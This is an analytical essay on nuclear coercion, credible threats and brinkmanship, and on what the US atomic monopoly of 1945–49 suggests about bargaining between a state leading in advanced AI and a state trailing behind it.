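In the worked example, defences led the trailing state to spend less. North Korea has instead kept building, and has favoured missiles designed to get past defences. One explanation is that it wants to be sure of doing a certain amount of damage, whatever that costs. In the example, a state that insisted on being able to do 80 of harm would have to raise its spending from 16 to 64 after the leader's defences halved the harm that a given amount of spending could do.

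It is harder to say how much the weapons have improved North Korea's security. American intelligence agencies report that its leader, Kim Jong Un, sees them as a "guarantor of regime security". Nobody has invaded the country since its first nuclear test in 2006, but nobody had invaded in the 53 years before that either. Its artillery could already hit Seoul, so any attack on North Korea, including a preventive one, risked very heavy losses.

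North Korea's nuclear weapons have brought it attention. President Trump met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) records that in August 2026 Trump called their good relationship "a good thing" because North Korea had 57 warheads, and said in the same exchange that Iran could not be allowed to have one. Kim is now in a position to turn meetings down. PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he ignored an offer from Trump to meet and days later called for more nuclear weapons.

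North Korea has had far less success in forcing concessions. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, but that deal collapsed within a decade. The three summits with Trump produced no lasting agreement. Sanctions remain, and the United States, South Korea and Japan still formally demand complete denuclearisation. A former American official quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit* (2026) thought Trump might offer tacit acceptance of the arsenal and a peace treaty, neither of which North Korea has obtained in its 20 years as a nuclear power.

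North Korea's biggest recent windfall came from helping Russia in the war in Ukraine. South Korean intelligence estimates that Russia provided between $7.7 billion and $14 billion in money and other benefits over three years in return for troops and supplies, DW reports. Even the lower figure is more than twice the top South Korean estimate of what North Korea's nuclear programme had cost by 2016.

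## When a threat of catastrophe is believed

In the AI example, the trailing state gets 32.5 only if the leader believes the trailing state would spoil the leader's AI projects if talks broke down. The leader has good reason to doubt this, because doing so would hurt the trailing state too. If neither side is bound to its threat, an agreement splits the total 75 to 25.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the economist Daniel Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

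A forfeit is something the threatener loses by backing down. Suppose the trailing state's government has publicly vowed to spoil if the talks fail, and would lose 12 by breaking the vow. If the leader suppresses it, the trailing state gets −12 by standing aside and −10 by spoiling, so it would spoil. The leader needs no commitment of its own, because against a state that spoils, it gets 25 by suppressing and only 20 by coexisting. The disagreement point is again (25, −10), and the trailing state gets 32.5 instead of 25.

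The forfeit has to be larger than what the trailing state would lose by carrying out the threat, which here is 10. If spoiling led to a nuclear war that left the state with −500, a forfeit of 12 would be far too small to make the threat believable. A large enough forfeit would be hard to find, because a government has little to stake that it values more than the country itself.

### Threats that leave something to chance

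A state can credibly threaten a catastrophe it would never choose if it doesn't fully control whether the catastrophe happens. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other has no reason to believe the threat, since both would drown. But if the first starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if neither wants it to, and rowing becomes the safer choice.

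Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. A person standing on it may slip despite trying hard to stay up, and drag down anyone roped to them.

The risk comes from how governments behave in a crisis. They act on incomplete evidence and false alarms, misjudge each other's commitments, and may make decisions that depend on who happens to be in the room. McDermott points out that leaders' emotions can also introduce chance. Schelling distinguished this kind of risk from keeping an enemy guessing about what a state will decide. An enemy can often tell that a state would rather not retaliate, but it cannot predict how an accident will turn out.

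Leaving catastrophe to chance is especially useful for compellence, which means forcing another state to make a concession. A state that wants to deter an attack can make its threat and wait, but a state that wants a concession usually has to start doing something harmful and keep doing it until the other side complies. It can start something that carries a small risk of catastrophe, but not something that makes catastrophe certain, because then there would be nothing left to bargain over.

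Schelling imagined that a European country with a few nuclear weapons wanted Soviet troops out of Hungary. Moscow would ignore a threat to devastate the Soviet Union, since carrying it out would be suicidal for the smaller country. So the country sends one missile a day, each with a device that sets off its warhead at random. Every day brings some risk of a general war, and Moscow can end that risk by withdrawing. A trailing state would be using a milder version of this tactic if it disrupted a leader's AI projects week after week until the leader agreed to share them.

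### The highest risk worth running

Ellsberg's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster that a party will accept before it gives in. Suppose a state stands firm, and the chance that this ends in disaster is p. Otherwise the rival gives way. The state can then expect:

(1 − p) × win + p × disaster

This is better than giving in as long as p is below:

(win − give in) / (win − disaster)

The numerator is what the state gains by winning instead of giving in. The denominator is the difference between its best and worst results. In the AI example, the trailing state gets 32.5 if it wins. If it gives in, it may get the 22.5 that a state with no power to spoil would get, or the leader may leave it with nothing.

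| What giving in means | Win | Give in | Disaster | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller share | 32.5 | 22.5 | −10 | 24% |
| Total defeat | 32.5 | 0 | −10 | 76% |
| A smaller share, with a far worse disaster | 32.5 | 22.5 | −500 | 2% |
| Total defeat, with a far worse disaster | 32.5 | 0 | −500 | 6% |

A trailing state that faces total defeat can make a more credible threat because it has less to lose by standing firm. The leader can therefore weaken the threat by making a tolerable offer. If the trailing state's payoff from giving in is 22.5 instead of zero, the risk it will accept falls from 76% to 24%. Schelling similarly warned that an enemy with no tolerable way out may react like a trapped lion.

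A larger catastrophe makes the threat less credible, but it also makes the leader more cautious. The leader gets 77.5 if the trailing state gives in, 67.5 if the leader itself concedes, and 25 if the trailing state spoils. Its critical risk is 10 / 52.5, or 19%, so it should concede if it thinks the chance of the trailing state spoiling is higher than that. If disaster would leave both sides with −500, the critical risk falls to 1.7% for the leader and 1.9% for the trailing state, so the trailing state still tolerates slightly more risk. But nobody can measure the risk of a nuclear war to a fraction of a percentage point, so either side could easily exceed its critical risk.

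The limits also restrict how long a standoff can last. Schelling gave the example of a 1% risk of disaster each week. At that rate, a trailing state with a limit of 24% could continue for about half a year, if it expected the leader to give way by then. With a limit of 2%, it would have to stop within two weeks.

In the models of brinkmanship that the political scientist Robert Powell built in the 1980s, two states take turns choosing whether to back down or raise the risk of catastrophe. If each knew how much risk the other would accept, the state willing to accept less would back down at once. A dangerous crisis happens because neither knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

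Military strength hardly matters in those models, which is odd, since a state winning on the battlefield has less need to frighten its opponent. In Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), by contrast, a challenger that uses more of its military power puts more pressure on the defender but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A state leading in AI might therefore hold back much of its strength against a trailing state that was fighting for survival.

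The leading state may be able to ease this trade-off if its conventional forces are good enough. *Threading the Needle* (2025) sets out a theory of when limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state. One condition is that the challenger has a military option that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. If advanced AI gave the leading state more such options, the trailing state would find it harder to turn a small conflict into a frightening one.

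### Automatic retaliation and delegated authority

A state can also take the decision away from its future leaders. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a doomsday machine in which a computer would trigger a device that destroys all human life if an enemy did something on a prohibited list. The machine would be frightening and nearly certain to work, but Kahn objected that nobody could control it and that a fault or a misjudged provocation would kill everyone.

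The Soviet Union put a more limited system, Perimeter, into service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The system was therefore not fully automatic.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have made Soviet threats more believable in Washington. Its likely benefit was that Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire on a warning that might be false, because they knew that retaliation could follow even if they were dead. No one has tested how well such a system would deter an enemy that knew about it.

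Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans at RAND, thought that the American and Russian arsenals were already doomsday machines because of their size. 80,000 Hours reports his claim that the nuclear winter from one side's attack would starve most people in the attacker's own country within a year, even if the victim never fired back. This prospect would deter a full-scale attack only if the leader considering it believed in the nuclear winter, and it would not deter an attack too small to cause one.

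Delegation leaves the decision to retaliate with people instead of machines. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country came under attack and they could not reach the president. Delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the head of government. It also makes accidents more likely, because more people can start a nuclear war.

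A state that secretly delegates authority over its weapons runs a risk of catastrophe without gaining bargaining power from it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. This was a real threat that left something to chance, but it put no pressure on American leaders because they did not know about the torpedo.

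### A reputation for irrationality

Another of Ellsberg's 1959 lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness", was about the advantage of seeming irrational. If a leader appears not to care how much carrying out a threat would hurt their own country, that harm no longer makes the threat hard to believe.

In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert that Soviet intelligence was meant to notice. He hoped Moscow would fear he was out of control and press North Vietnam to make concessions. North Vietnam made none, and American troops went on fighting for more than three years. Soviet leaders may not have understood what the alert was for, and one failure does not show that the tactic never works. In a 2019 study that compared the reputations of a wider range of leaders, the political scientist Roseanne McManus found that seeming mad generally weakens deterrence in ordinary times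 and helps in crises only under some conditions.

A likely reason is that a threat has to come with a promise not to carry it out if the enemy complies. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction may work only if the enemy expects that promise to be kept. If a leader seems mad enough to start a nuclear war, the enemy may fear that he will start one even after getting what he asked for.

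### Whether a rational agent can mean it

Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent could sincerely intend ruinous retaliation. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky, because spies might discover the bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

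Kavka concludes that it may be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. A deterrent intention matters mainly because of its effect on the enemy, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. Other intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, which is why most people assume that intending to do wrong is itself wrong.

But a rational and moral agent cannot simply decide to sincerely intend retaliation, because it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka thinks the agent might have to corrupt itself, for instance through re-education that made it value revenge over innocent lives. Its future self could then be relied on to retaliate, as an automatic system or a vengeful officer could. Kavka admits that cases this pure would be rare, because bluffing usually has a reasonable chance of working.

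In a 1984 article, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning was sensible only if a prior commitment guaranteed retaliation. On their view, a state still needs something like a machine that retaliates automatically or a forfeit it would lose by not retaliating.

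Gauthier later withdrew much of the argument. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) compares threats with promises. A farmer whose crops ripen first can sincerely promise to help a neighbour next week in return for help today. Keeping the promise takes effort, but the farmer still ends up better off than if neither had helped. Carrying out a failed threat, by contrast, normally leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat.

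Gauthier accepts that carrying out a failed threat can be rational if it is part of a wider policy that still benefits the agent overall, such as a firm's practice of retaliating against rivals that cut prices. In the AI example, a successful threat raises the trailing state's share from 25 to 32.5, a gain of 7.5. A failed threat leaves it with −10 instead of 25, a loss of 35, so five successes would make up for one failure. If a failed threat left the state with −500, it would take 70 successes to make up for it. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", meaning one whose failure would be utterly disastrous for the agent.

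Lewis thought that real nuclear deterrence avoids the paradox because nobody would know that retaliation was pointless. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country had survived or how many weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might be useless, or it might be the only way to save what remained. The president could therefore plan to retaliate if it seemed right at the time, and not otherwise, and that would be frightening enough to deter an attack. This convincingly explains how a state could mean its threat to retaliate after an invasion or a nuclear strike. It is much less helpful to a state that threatens nuclear war to get a larger share of AI wealth, since that state would know it still had a country to lose.

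### What nuclear threats have won

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that states with nuclear weapons are not good at forcing concessions. They should be, if threats of catastrophe were easy to believe. The two political scientists expanded the study in a 2017 book. Its chapter *Standoffs* uses a data set of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states made a demand of another and threatened force if it refused. A threat counts as a success if the target gives way without a large-scale military fight.

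Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20% of their attempts at coercion and other states in 32%, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a book review from the Arms Control Association. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states did even worse, succeeding 16% of the time. But they made only about 50 attempts in all and succeeded in 10, so six more successes would have matched the other states' rate. There is no sign of a large nuclear advantage in these figures, but there are too few cases to show that nuclear weapons are a handicap.

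Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for the poor record. Nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed city but are of little use for capturing it. Using them would bring an international backlash. The state making the demand also rarely has enough at stake to accept such consequences. In 1956, Britain's nuclear weapons did not help it force Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal. Brinkmanship could in theory overcome the problem, but leaders usually avoid it because they dislike giving up control.

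The third reason would not apply to a trailing state that expected to lose its independence if the leader built superintelligence. That state would be making a demand, perhaps that the leader stop a project, but it would have as much at stake as a country defending itself. The low success rate is therefore a better guide to cases where a trailing state wants a larger share than to cases where it fears total defeat.

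Using a different data set, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found instead that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises in that data set involved no coercive threat. The data set also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although Iraq had rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the United States had to fight. Kroenig had earlier defended the finding in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, arguing that every data set has limitations, that scholars have long accepted this one, and that the result holds up under many tests. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are better suited to measuring whether threats work, because Kroenig's count a crisis as won however the state came out ahead.

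Neither kind of count measures how much a successful threat is worth. Another writer in Duck of Minerva imagined strong states that demand 90% of what is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If both succeed half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states get three times as much. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the 2017 book, raises the further problem that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so they may face harder disputes than other states do.

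Targets also choose which disputes to enter. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that states usually avoid nuclear crises they expect to lose. The crises that do happen tend to involve well-matched opponents, so nuclear weapons appear to make little difference. A nuclear advantage should matter more when a demand surprises the target, leaving it no chance to avoid the crisis. In a 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They expect surprise to help a state that can do far more nuclear damage than its target can, an advantage China would not have over the United States.

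## What leverage the Soviet Union had when only America had the bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The historian Michael Gordin pointed out in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that this is the only period in which a single country has had the power to use them. For those four years the Soviet Union was in roughly the position of a state that has fallen behind in AI. It could not answer a nuclear attack with one of its own and could barely reach the American mainland, but it still had to negotiate the terms of the peace with the United States, which had already used the bomb on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

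### A small arsenal and a large army

America's arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly. The political scientist Paul Avey gives these figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*:

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The United States would have been slow to use its bombs. From 1946 to mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and those aircraft needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. An assembly crew of 39 took nearly two days to put together one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the crews together could prepare two a day. After General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no aircrew hit the target. Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet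 Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). When President Truman learned in 1947 how few bombs the country had, he "looked grim and gray", as someone in the room recalled.

The Soviet Union's strength was its army. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. Between 30 and 35 of them were in Eastern Europe, outside Soviet borders. In March 1949 the British estimated that the West could muster only ten divisions, plus some brigades, against an attack. American intelligence rated a Soviet division at half to two-thirds the strength of an American one. Even by that measure, the force in Eastern Europe was equivalent to 15 to 23 American divisions, and most of the Soviet army stood behind it. A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 stated that the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as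 far as Cairo, in about six months.

The Red Army gave Moscow a counter-threat. It could seize Western Europe in response to an atomic attack, even though it could not stop one. American officials feared that a Soviet Union with Western Europe's industry would eventually be strong enough to endanger the United States itself.

The Soviet threat to march west if America bombed Moscow was also easy to believe. Once a war had started, the Soviet Union would have wanted to advance anyway, to capture western Europe's industry and the bases American bombers needed. By contrast, a state that is behind in AI and threatens to sabotage data centres has to convince the leading state that it would accept a loss to carry out the threat.

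But the Soviet Union could not expect to benefit from such a war. American planners assumed that their troops would retreat, that bombers would wear down Soviet industry, and that the United States would then use its much larger economy to build an army to retake Europe. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the emergency plan of December 1949 as close to a repeat of the Second World War from 1942 onwards.

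### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic offensive would achieve. Six officers from the army, navy and air force, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, answered in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The officers were told to assume that every bomb would reach its target, so their estimates were a best case for the attacker.

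They expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, though not permanently. It could kill up to 2.7 million people and harm another 4 million. Oil refining would suffer most, and fuel shortages would progressively weaken the Soviet armed forces.

But the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population. Most Soviet people would resent the United States and become more willing to fight. The army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe "would not be seriously impaired". The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war with Germany and had kept fighting.

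Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war machine, and thought that using it early would have great advantages. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but added that nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects.

The United States also could not have carried out the offensive during most of its nuclear monopoly. In 1948 it had too few bombs to drop even one on each of the 70 cities.

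### London and Iran

The first diplomatic test came in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London. Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted the Soviet Union to accept broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which its troops occupied. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted a share in the control of Japan, which American troops occupied, and a trusteeship over part of Libya. Britain's foreign secretary later confirmed to Parliament that the ministers had not discussed international control of the bomb (Hansard, 1945).

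Stalin directed Molotov by cable from Moscow. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, quotes the cables and concludes that Stalin saw extra toughness as the best way to devalue the American bomb. Molotov was willing to make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. Stalin ordered him to show "complete adamancy" even if the Americans offered concessions, and told him not to grieve if the conference failed. The conference broke up in early October without a joint statement, and neither side had conceded anything important.

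Byrnes moved first. At a second conference, in Moscow that December, the United States agreed to recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments after minor changes. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record that Byrnes also accepted a Soviet demand that a new United Nations commission on atomic energy report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In return, Stalin settled for a largely advisory role in Japan. He had already dropped his request for an occupation zone there in August, after Truman refused it. Both governments gave way in countries where the other had troops, the United States in Romania and Bulgaria and the Soviet Union in Japan.

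In Iran, the Soviet Union made most of the concessions. It had sent troops there in 1941 and kept them past the agreed withdrawal date of March 2, 1946. Iran complained to the United Nations with American support, and the troops left by May. Iran had promised the Soviet Union oil rights but later broke that promise, and the troops did not return.

It is hard to tell how much the bomb influenced Stalin's decision to withdraw from Iran in 1946. Truman said years later that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The promise of oil also gave Stalin a reason to leave. That year he also pressed Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and gave up when Turkey, Britain and the United States resisted.

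### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

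The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and inspection would come later. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet agreement. Neither side gave way on the order of the steps or on the veto.

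Both sides faced a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed in return for a promise it could not check. According to a 1946 paper published by the State Department, no realistic inspection system was yet apparent. The paper still called for every effort to find one, because the alternative was an arms race.

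The monopoly did not help Washington reach a deal, because the Soviet Union would soon have its own bomb if the talks failed and the United States did not attack. Stalin had ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and in 1946 his government aimed to test a bomb around the start of 1948.

### The Berlin blockade

In the first half of 1948, the United States, Britain and France prepared to create a West German state. Stalin feared that a recovered Germany would join a bloc against him. West Berlin was vulnerable because it lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. When the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, the Soviet Union cut their road, rail and water routes to the city, completing the blockade on June 24. In August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that he wanted to discuss Germany as a whole, and that there would be nothing left to discuss if they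 set up a West German government.

The Western powers supplied the city by air. Truman rejected a proposal by Lucius Clay, the American military governor, to send an armed convoy by road. The Soviet Union held back too. It did not jam the radars the airlift relied on, and its officials kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed the air routes. It also let West Berlin buy food and coal from the surrounding zone for much of the blockade.

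The airlift meant that Stalin could enforce the blockade only by starting a war, although his forces could easily have taken West Berlin or shot down the transport aircraft. In May 1949 he lifted the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, while the creation of a West German state went ahead. At that meeting the Soviet Union accepted an obligation to keep the Western routes to Berlin working, which strengthened the West's disputed rights of access.

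The United States tried only once to send a nuclear signal during the crisis, and the signal was weak. In July 1948 it announced that it would send 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs. Avey found no change in Soviet behaviour after they arrived. The Soviet Union was already careful, and its leaders expected the United States to use atomic weapons if a war broke out.

### Espionage and a show of indifference

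Soviet leaders probably knew that the bombers were a bluff. Spies had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. The historian Vojtech Mastny thinks that Soviet intelligence also accurately reported how many bombs the United States had. If so, Stalin knew more about the American stockpile than most of Congress did. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) says that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put American atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

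Stalin knew the American arsenal was small, but he did not dismiss it. He told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". Gromyko recalled that the general staff worried about what even 10 or 15 American bombs could do to Soviet cities. Six days after the Berlin blockade began, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, with Moscow as the priority.

In public Stalin played down the bomb, telling an interviewer in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. If Washington believed that threats would not move him, it had less reason to make any. Moscow also campaigned to ban the bomb, which made it politically harder to use.

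Holloway argues that Soviet leaders became less willing to compromise because they feared looking vulnerable to intimidation. That fear may have lost them a deal that Molotov was ready to make at the London conference.

### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found similar thinking in the American armed forces. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated preventive war in a classified memorandum. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the proposal to Truman without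 endorsing or criticising it.

Some of these proposals were for pre-emption, a strike on an enemy that is already preparing to attack. That is easier to justify than preventive war, which means attacking a country because it may be stronger in five years. Truman rejected preventive war outright, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College for publicly advocating preventive war.

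Material limits are a large part of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only it had the bomb. It could not have won quickly, and the attempt would have led to a Soviet occupation of its allies. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, who did much of the archival work on the early stockpile, showed that American forces were poorly prepared to carry out an atomic offensive.

But the United States was unready partly by choice. In August 1945 officials expected to produce about three bombs a month from September. At that rate the country would have had roughly 50 by the end of 1946, but it had nine. Technical trouble at the plutonium works caused some of the shortfall, but the country was also demobilising as fast as it could. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped for international control. These choices suggest that the government was not planning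 to attack.

American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how the question of when another country could build a bomb drove policy throughout the monopoly. Even so, the Soviet test surprised even people whose forecasts had been about right. A country that expects its lead to last several more years has little reason to start a terrible war now.

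The political scientist George Quester treated American restraint as a puzzle, because a monopoly is the obvious time for preventive war. Material limits alone cannot explain it, since the United States still did not attack when it had more than 1,000 bombs and a far better bomber force by 1953. By then, however, the Soviet Union could retaliate with some bombs of its own. Political and moral objections probably mattered throughout, but nobody knows whether they would have stopped Truman from attacking if he had been able to disarm the Soviet Union quickly and with few losses.

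### What the monopoly was worth

Historians disagree about how much the bomb affected Soviet behaviour. Holloway thinks it made Moscow more cautious about using force and more stubborn in negotiations. Avey largely agrees, but concedes there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders discussing American bombs when they made decisions about Berlin.

John Lewis Gaddis emphasised how little the United States got from its monopoly, and in a 1987 essay he described American leaders as deterring themselves because of practical limits, moral doubts and allied opinion. Marc Trachtenberg gave the nuclear balance more weight. He traced how the fear of losing a "wasting asset" shaped American strategy from 1949 to 1954, and found that officials took the idea of a showdown more seriously than earlier accounts had suggested. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argued in a 2008 book that the bomb made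 the Cold War almost unavoidable, because Stalin would not accept an American monopoly and the exposure of Soviet atomic spying ended American interest in sharing control.

Holloway's account fits the bargaining best, but much of it has a simpler explanation. Each side mostly kept what its troops held. The Soviet Union kept Romania and Bulgaria, and the United States kept Japan and its sector of Berlin. The same might have happened without the bomb. The bomb's effect is easier to see in what the Soviet Union did not do, such as jamming the airlift's radars, but fear of any war with the United States could explain that too.

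In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) use later crises to argue that a better arsenal gives a state little power to coerce others. The years of the American monopoly are a harder test of that view, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons at all. Even then, the United States could not make the Soviets leave Eastern Europe or accept the Baruch Plan.

### What carries over to a lead in AI

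The Soviet Union kept some bargaining power because it could seize something the United States valued, and the American bomb could not stop it from doing so. A state behind in AI would have similar bargaining power as long as the leader's AI could not neutralise that state's army, nuclear forces or other means of doing damage. China already has nuclear missiles that can reach the United States, so its counter-threat is much stronger than Stalin's was.

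The Soviet Union was also lucky in its timing. While it was catching up, the United States had few bombs and could deliver them only slowly, but the American arsenal more than tripled in 1949 alone. If the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in 1953, as the CIA expected, it would have faced hundreds of American bombs in its last years without one. An AI leader's advantage could grow much faster than that if AI speeds up AI research. Running more copies of a trained system takes only more computing power, whereas each extra bomb required more uranium or plutonium.

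A lead in AI could also bring broader advantages than the nuclear monopoly did. The bomb did not help the United States find Soviet atomic plants, intercept aircraft or expand its economy. Advanced AI might help with all three at once, weakening the trailing state's counter-threat as well as strengthening the leader's ability to attack. The leader might then expect much smaller losses from an attack than Truman did, and whether it attacked would depend more on its moral and political restraint.

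Espionage could help a trailing state more than it helped Stalin. His scientists had the design of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945 but needed four more years, largely because they had to find uranium and build the plants to process it. A spy who copied a trained AI model would bring home a finished product. The trailing state would still need enough chips to run it at scale, and China is furthest behind in chips.

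## Nuclear retaliation, and whether an AI lead could remove it

A trailing state with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy the leading state's cities without first defeating its armed forces. The threat works only if the trailing state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. If the leading state could use AI to remove this capability, it could demand far more of the trailing state.

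### What a second strike protects

In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

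The threat of nuclear retaliation limits what a stronger state can demand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. An AI leader that became a thousand times richer than China would face the same limit, as long as China could still destroy its cities.

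Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that a leader in AI could pick proxy wars and win them, but could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

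The leading state might also advance by steps that are each too small to justify a nuclear response. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which it builds up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while making deniable attacks on its rival's industry. This strategy is risky because nobody can predict which step will provoke retaliation, and a government that has tolerated a great deal may still react violently to a minor provocation.

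### Why destroying nearly everything may not be enough

An attacker can try to defeat a second strike by destroying the weapons, blocking the order to retaliate, or shooting down whatever the other side launches. A serious plan would probably combine all three.

Suppose the trailing state has 300 warheads, about half as many as China has. If an attack destroys each warhead with probability q, independently of the others, then 300 × (1 − q) survive on average. The chance that none survives is q³⁰⁰.

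| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

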